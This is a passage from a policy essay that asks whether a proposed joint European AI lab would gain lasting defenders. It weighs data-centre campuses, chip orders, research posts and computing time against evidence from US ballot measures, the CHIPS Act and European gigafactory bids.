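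A lab that trains its own models would give up more by sharing computing time, because it couldn't use the hours it gave to members. If it set aside a fifth of its capacity for 20 equal members, each would get 1% of the machine, or about 1,900 GB200 units. That is a useful amount, since the EU's spending limit for one AI factory, which is smaller than a gigafactory, would buy about 5,000. At cost, each member's time would be worth €256 million over three years, nearly three times the value of the contracts that a member without a campus would win. The lab would have a fifth less capacity to compete with American companies, which already have far more.

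Members that don't host a campus could also benefit from posts at the lab. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says CERN benefits all its members because scientists come to work there and later return to their home institutions. But allocating 3,000 posts by nationality would conflict with hiring the best people. The Centre for Future Generations says its proposed lab could not accept the nationality requirements that EuroHPC adopted.

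Dividends are less certain, since the lab would have to sell something customers prefer to existing models. Leicht points out in *The Moonshot* that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and that xAI now rents computing capacity to its competitor Anthropic.

Access to the lab's models is the easiest benefit to share equally, because a country without a data centre or a chip company can use a model as easily as a host can. But access gives a government a reason to keep paying only if leaving means losing it. The "Airbus for AI" would make its models free to everyone, including countries that never contributed. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the lab would also release its early models openly, then license more dangerous ones to selected firms and eventually run the most dangerous itself. Members would therefore have little exclusive access in the early years,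 when they were paying for the first chips and buildings.

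## Would data centres, chip orders and research posts create defenders of a joint AI lab?

No joint AI lab exists, so any claim about who would defend one is an inference from similar cases. There are recent cases involving each of the lab's main resources. American voters have fought over data centres, Congress has considered whether to keep subsidising chip factories, and Swiss researchers have lost and regained access to European programmes.

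### A large building with few jobs

Data centres bring far more work during construction than afterwards. Virginia's legislative auditors estimate that the industry supports about 74,000 jobs in the state, about 59,000 of them temporary construction jobs (cited in George Mason University, 2026). About 15,000 are permanent, or roughly 50 per site, and contractors hold half of those. Many of the builders are specialists from outside the area, according to Oklahoma State University Extension, so they probably don't vote where the data centre is.

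Companies tend to build data centres in places that are already growing, so it is hard to tell how many of the permanent jobs would have existed anyway. To address this, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright's *New evidence on data center employment effects*, published by Brookings, compares places where a large data centre opened with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Over a decade, a first large data centre raised employment in data processing by 56% and in telecommunications by 43%, which came to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%. The study had only 52 cancelled projects to compare with, and if some of them failed because the local economy was weakening, these estimates are too high.

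Local tax revenue is often a better reason to want a data centre. The industry provides up to about 30% of that revenue in some Virginia jurisdictions, according to *Data Centers*, a page by the builders' trade association AGC. A county official who depends on that money has good reason to defend the industry. State officials have less reason, because Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 budget year, or about $107,000 for each permanent job. The auditors found that the state recovers roughly 48 cents of every exempted dollar through other revenue, which reduces the net cost to about $55,000 per job.

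A joint lab might not even bring its host local taxes. International organisations such as CERN usually pay no direct taxes, and a lab set up by treaty would probably ask for the same exemption. Unless the members agreed to pay the district something instead, the lab's campus would lack much of what makes data centres attractive to local officials.

### Voters who wanted tighter controls

Data centres also reverse the usual politics of public works, in which a few places gain visibly and everyone else pays without noticing. Neighbours notice the noise, the demand for water and the loss of farmland. In the PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 American states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, and Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. If customers paid all of that share, it would cost about $125 per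 resident, compared with about three dollars for the science programme in the example with 435 districts.

More than 100 American communities have temporarily banned new data centres. By 4 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured tighter controls in 46 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, so the count overstates how unpopular data centres are generally. But opposition has spread beyond places facing a proposed project. Boise, Idaho, banned very large data centres a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build one. The Memphis council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then approved a 135-day pause by 7 to 5.

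*How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) describes Ohio as the centre of the movement against data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium. Both are Democrats who campaigned on many other issues in a good year for their party, so their victories are weaker evidence than the ballot measures.

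In spring 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centres. Governor Janet Mills said she supported a pause in principle, but she vetoed the bill because it would have stopped a $550 million conversion of a closed mill in the town of Jay (Fortune (2026)). She also signed a separate law that denies data centres state tax incentives. She was willing to defend one project in a town that had lost a large employer, but not the industry. This fits Rebecca Thorpe's argument that local spending matters most where the economy has little else. A joint lab would probably find its best local allies in towns like Jay.

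### European governments want to be hosts

European governments are competing for data centres that many American towns want to keep out. The EU raised the number of planned AI gigafactories to seven after strong interest in the first round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Portugal is offering Sines, which has a deep-water port, undersea cables and plenty of power, along with up to €200 million of public money for computing time (The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026)). Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France plans to contribute €100 million.

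The most interesting bid for a joint lab is a proposal by five companies, including the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and the Estonian energy storage company Skeleton, to build a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). A lab can't put a campus in every member country, but a consortium like this could give companies in several countries a stake in one campus.

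The competition has been slower than the early interest suggested. In October the EU moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because it had received no bids (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The lack of bids may mean little, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. But some governments were also slow to secure their share of the money.

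The European bids are consistent with the American votes because different people made the decisions. Ministers and companies are bidding for gigafactories, largely to obtain computing capacity and depend less on American suppliers. The people who would live next to the buildings have had much less say. A minister who wins a site could still face the same opposition American officials have met, once residents learn what the site will do to their electricity bills.

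### The host may only need a tenant

A region that fought to get a campus might not fight to keep the lab in it, because the campus could serve other customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that under the gigafactory rules, governments promise only to buy computing time once a site is running. If states only match the EU's 17% of the equipment cost, other customers have to cover about two-thirds. Those customers can include large American cloud companies, which already rent much of Europe's new data centre space.

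Suppose a lab's campus brings its region €40 million a year in wages and other income, and the lab would otherwise stay for ten more years. If it leaves and the building stays empty, the region loses €400 million. If there is a 90% chance that a cloud company moves in after one year and fully replaces that income, the expected loss falls to €76 million. In this invented example, the region has less than a fifth as much reason to fight to keep the lab.

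When other towns refuse new data centres, a building that already has planning permission and a grid connection becomes more valuable, so a replacement tenant would be easier to find. The host would fight hardest for the lab if demand for computing collapsed and nobody else wanted the building, which is also when governments would have the least reason to keep paying for the lab.

The host region would also have influence over only its own national government, so it could do nothing in the parliament of a member without a campus that wanted to leave. If the host government wanted to leave, it could offer to turn the campus into a national facility, which might satisfy the region.

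### How Congress answered Trump on chips

The United States has already tested whether chip factories create defenders. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion to expand the American semiconductor industry. On 4 March 2025 President Trump called the act a "horrible, horrible thing" in a speech to Congress and told the House speaker to get rid of it.

Two Texas Republicans, Senator John Cornyn and Representative Michael McCaul, defended the CHIPS Act. Their state stood to lose up to $4.7 billion for Samsung and $900 million for Texas Instruments, among other funding, according to The Texas Tribune's *Two Texans in Congress defend CHIPS Act* (2025). But Cornyn and McCaul had introduced the original bill in 2020, before the government awarded any of this money, so the awards can't have created their support. Texas's other senator, Ted Cruz, represents the same factories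 but had voted against the act, and his office did not give his current position in time for the article.

Ohio is a harder test because most of its Republicans had less history with the CHIPS Act. Intel was building a $28 billion factory near Columbus and had been offered a large subsidy under the act. The company had promised 3,000 long-term jobs and 7,000 in construction, many times what a data centre offers. For WCPO's *The CHIPS Act brought Intel to Ohio. Trump wants it gone*, a reporter asked each of the state's 12 Republican members of Congress how they would vote on repeal. None answered, and only Senator Jon Husted, who had championed the factory as lieutenant governor, fully supported the act.

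The other senator, Bernie Moreno, said after the 2024 election that the government should honour its commitments. Roll Call's *Ohio officials hopeful Intel gets plant funds targeted by Trump* (2025) reports that by March he was praising Trump's plan to use tariffs instead. Troy Balderson, whose district includes the site, said Intel had promised to build with or without federal money and Ohioans expected it to do so. Local leaders near the battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky made the same assumption about clean energy subsidies. Legislators who believe a factory will be built anyway can value it highly without defending the programme that pays for it.

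People outside Congress were more willing to object. The head of Ohio's building trades council said of the president, "Grandpa's lost his mind." A year earlier, 18 regional business groups, 11 of them from Ohio, had pressed President Biden to release the money faster. The firms and workers therefore knew where the money came from and had lobbied for it, but most of the state's Republicans still avoided taking a position.

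### What survived, and what didn't

Congress never voted on repealing the CHIPS Act. In The Hill's *GOP lawmakers balk at Trump’s call to repeal CHIPS Act*, Republican senators gave several reasons against repeal. Thom Tillis of North Carolina pointed out that it would need 60 votes in the Senate, and doubted that the whole act could be repealed through a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Cornyn said the money was "essentially spent" and that chip production was vital to national security. Any of these reasons could have been enough to prevent repeal, even if local factories had no influence on the senators.

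The details of what happened next are more revealing.

| Part of the CHIPS Act | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Grants to Intel | The government exchanged $5.7 billion of unpaid grants, plus $3.2 billion from a defence programme, for 10% of the company |
| Tax credit for chip factories | Congress raised it from 25% to 35% in 2025, but it expires on 31 December 2026 |
| National research centre | The Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion and cancelled three sites |
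| New awards to companies | The Commerce Department proposed $874 million for seven companies in 2026 |

The sums for Intel come from ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025), and the sums for new awards come from Cytera's *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (2026).

Congress raised the chip credit in the same law that cut the clean energy credits. Both industries had announced large investments in Republican states, so local spending alone can't explain the difference. In 2022, 17 Republican senators and 24 Republican House members voted for the CHIPS Act, while none voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. Local factories may help a programme most when the governing party already partly accepts it. If so, early support from several parties could help a joint lab more than another contract in a marginal constituency.

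The research centre is the part that most resembles a joint AI lab. Natcast, a non-profit that the government created in 2023, was to run it for the whole industry, with sites in New York, California and Arizona. The New York site alone was due to receive up to $825 million. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared Natcast's funding agreement invalid, citing a Justice Department opinion that Natcast had been created illegally. Natcast laid off most of its staff (Zhang 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*).

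Companies had spent years helping to plan the centre, but they had little reason to fight for it once the department promised to spend the same money on chip research elsewhere and each could apply for its own grant. Few jobs were at stake at the sites, too, because approvals had stalled since January. Natcast's founders had made it independent partly to protect it from changes in government funding, but the new administration refused to recognise the agreement.

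According to Zhang's sources, Natcast was modelled on imec, a research centre in Belgium. Imec began in 1984 entirely on government money, and by 2024 industry provided 75% of its budget. Companies that pay for research have shown that they want it, so they may defend a lab more reliably than companies that only sell things to it. But imec took decades to reach that point, and a joint AI lab would need defenders in its first few years.

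### One customer among many

In 2026, chip companies have concentrated their lobbying on the tax credit. SEMI, a trade association for the industry's suppliers, brought tax executives to Congress in July to ask for an extension (SEMI, 2026). The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate's tax committee backed the idea in August. In November, Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the credit for five years. Samsung has factories in Cornyn's state, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has factories in Kelly's (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). Cornyn will leave the Senate in January, when Talarico takes his seat.

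The credit also has opponents. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), from the Cato Institute, which favours smaller government, calls it a subsidy for data centres and argues for letting it expire. If that description catches on, anger about electricity bills could also hurt the chip factories.

A tax credit helps a chipmaker no matter who buys its chips, but an order from a joint lab helps only the company that wins it. For a large supplier, that order would be small. Under the Centre for Future Generations' budget, the lab would spend €12.6 billion on chips over three years, or about $4.8 billion a year. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* reports that industry groups told Congress world demand for semiconductors could exceed $1.6 trillion by 2027. The lab's yearly spending would be about 0.3% of that. Its share of one supplier's sales would be larger,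 because the forecast covers all chips, including those in cars and phones.

A chipmaker that can already sell everything it makes would lose almost nothing if the lab cancelled an order, because it could sell the chips to another customer, perhaps at a higher price. ITER's suppliers, by contrast, had no other buyer for a half-finished fusion reactor magnet. A chipmaker with spare capacity would care more about losing the order, but governments are most likely to place large orders for AI chips when other buyers' demand is also high.

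Small companies are more promising defenders. Proposed American awards in 2026 included up to $245 million for Kepler, which is developing memory for AI, and up to $140 million for Multibeam, which makes equipment for stacking and connecting chips. An order of that size from a joint lab could decide whether a European start-up survived, so the start-up would probably fight to keep it. But the lab would take a risk on hardware to get that support, so it might do better to buy cooling, storage or networking equipment from young companies and the main processors from established ones.

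### Researchers with somewhere else to go

AI researchers may be less committed defenders of a joint lab than the physicists who kept Austria in CERN in 2009. The physicists could not take their experiments to a private accelerator, but an AI engineer can often move to a company that pays more, sometimes without changing cities. Engineers who can find such a job quickly have little reason to petition a minister to protect the lab. The proposed lab's budget of €500,000 a year per employee is a sign of how strong the competition for staff would be.

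The research posts would also do little to keep most countries in the lab, because most of the staff would live abroad. If 20 countries filled the lab's 3,000 posts equally, each would have 150 citizens working there, mostly at the central hub. They could write to newspapers at home, but no mayor in their home country would lose their taxes if they came back. The city with the hub would gain all 3,000 jobs, perhaps 15 times as many as a data-centre campus would provide, so it would have a much stronger reason to defend the lab than any region that hosted only a data centre.

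Switzerland's experience is mixed evidence on whether researchers would be an effective lobby for staying in a joint lab. Swiss universities had their own government's support for rejoining the EU's research programmes, but they did not regain access to Horizon Europe until January 2025. A country's own government would decide whether to leave a joint lab, so its researchers would have more influence over that decision than Swiss researchers had over the EU's. But a government that wanted to leave could weaken its researchers' opposition with substitute grants like those the Swiss government paid.

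Swiss support for joining a European AI lab was weaker. When the European Commission's president promised a "CERN for AI" in February 2025, a Commission spokeswoman said such an initiative would normally be for EU countries. The Swiss communications ministry said it was open to cooperation but was not in concrete discussions about taking part, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The lab did not yet exist, so researchers had little to campaign for. Switzerland also had alternatives, including one of the world's most powerful supercomputers and research offices opened there by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

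University researchers who use the lab's computers could be better defenders than its employees, because they would stay in their own countries and few could afford the same computing time on their grants. If the lab gave a member 1% of its machines, 200 research groups there could each use about 19 AI processors all year. At cost, that would be worth roughly €430,000 a year to each group, as much as a substantial research grant. Two hundred professors, backed by their students and universities, could mount a sizeable campaign to keep their country in the lab.

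### Companies and security agencies against the lab

A national AI company might regard the lab as a competitor for engineers, chips and public money. If the lab gave its models away, it would also undercut companies that sell access to similar ones. This is inference, because no company has yet had a joint AI lab to lobby against. But American fusion companies already stand to gain from the White House's plan to cut ITER. An AI company could likewise offer its government an alternative to the joint lab, and promise to keep all the money at home.

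Some companies would support the lab. A firm too small to train its own frontier model might want to build products on the lab's model. Cloud companies could support building a campus but oppose the lab, hoping to rent the building themselves. A lab that only tested models for safety would threaten fewer companies' sales, though companies might worry about what the tests would find.

Security agencies could be more dangerous opponents because governments are reluctant to overrule them about secrets. The EU already excludes non-members from some projects in fields such as cyber security. In a lab with 20 members, each country would have to trust the other 19 to vet their staff. An agency that thought one of them careless might ask its own government to withhold people or data. Such objections would probably grow as the models became more capable, which is also when members would most want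 access.

National security arguments helped protect the CHIPS Act, but they were about production at home. Husted said that making chips in Ohio would ensure that China did not win. An American senator could use the same reasoning against sharing a lab with foreign governments. In a smaller country that could not realistically develop a frontier model alone, national security could be an argument for the lab, because the alternative is to depend on a foreign company over which the government has no control.

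### Which defenders to expect

An optimist could reasonably expect a successful lab to be hard to leave. Hundreds of university groups would depend on its computers, start-ups would be using its models, and a town that had lost its factory might have a campus. A minister who proposed leaving would hear from all of them within days. Unlike most of ITER's small suppliers and their neighbours, they would know exactly what they stood to lose. They might not need to campaign for long, since Austria's chancellor overruled his science minister's plan to leave CERN eleven days after it was announced.

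The best argument against this is that a government could offer nearly all of these defenders a substitute. The town needs a tenant, the professors need processors and the engineers need jobs, but none of these has to come from a joint lab. In the example with 20 equal members, a country without a campus pays €1.5 billion and gets computing time that costs €256 million to provide. If it left and bought the same computing time commercially for twice that amount, it would still save almost €1 billion.

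That argument seems stronger while the lab is new. It would weaken if the lab developed something members could not buy, such as a model it shared only with them or tests that companies allowed nobody else to run. Until then, computing time for universities looks most likely to create defenders, followed by the posts at the hub. Campuses would help in a few carefully chosen places, and large chip orders would probably create almost no defenders.

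The most dependable members would probably be mid-sized countries that have good universities but no leading AI company, and the country that hosts the hub. The United States would be among the least dependable, because it has alternatives to everything the lab could offer. A small country with no campus and few AI researchers would also have little reason to stay, and hardly anyone there would object if it left.
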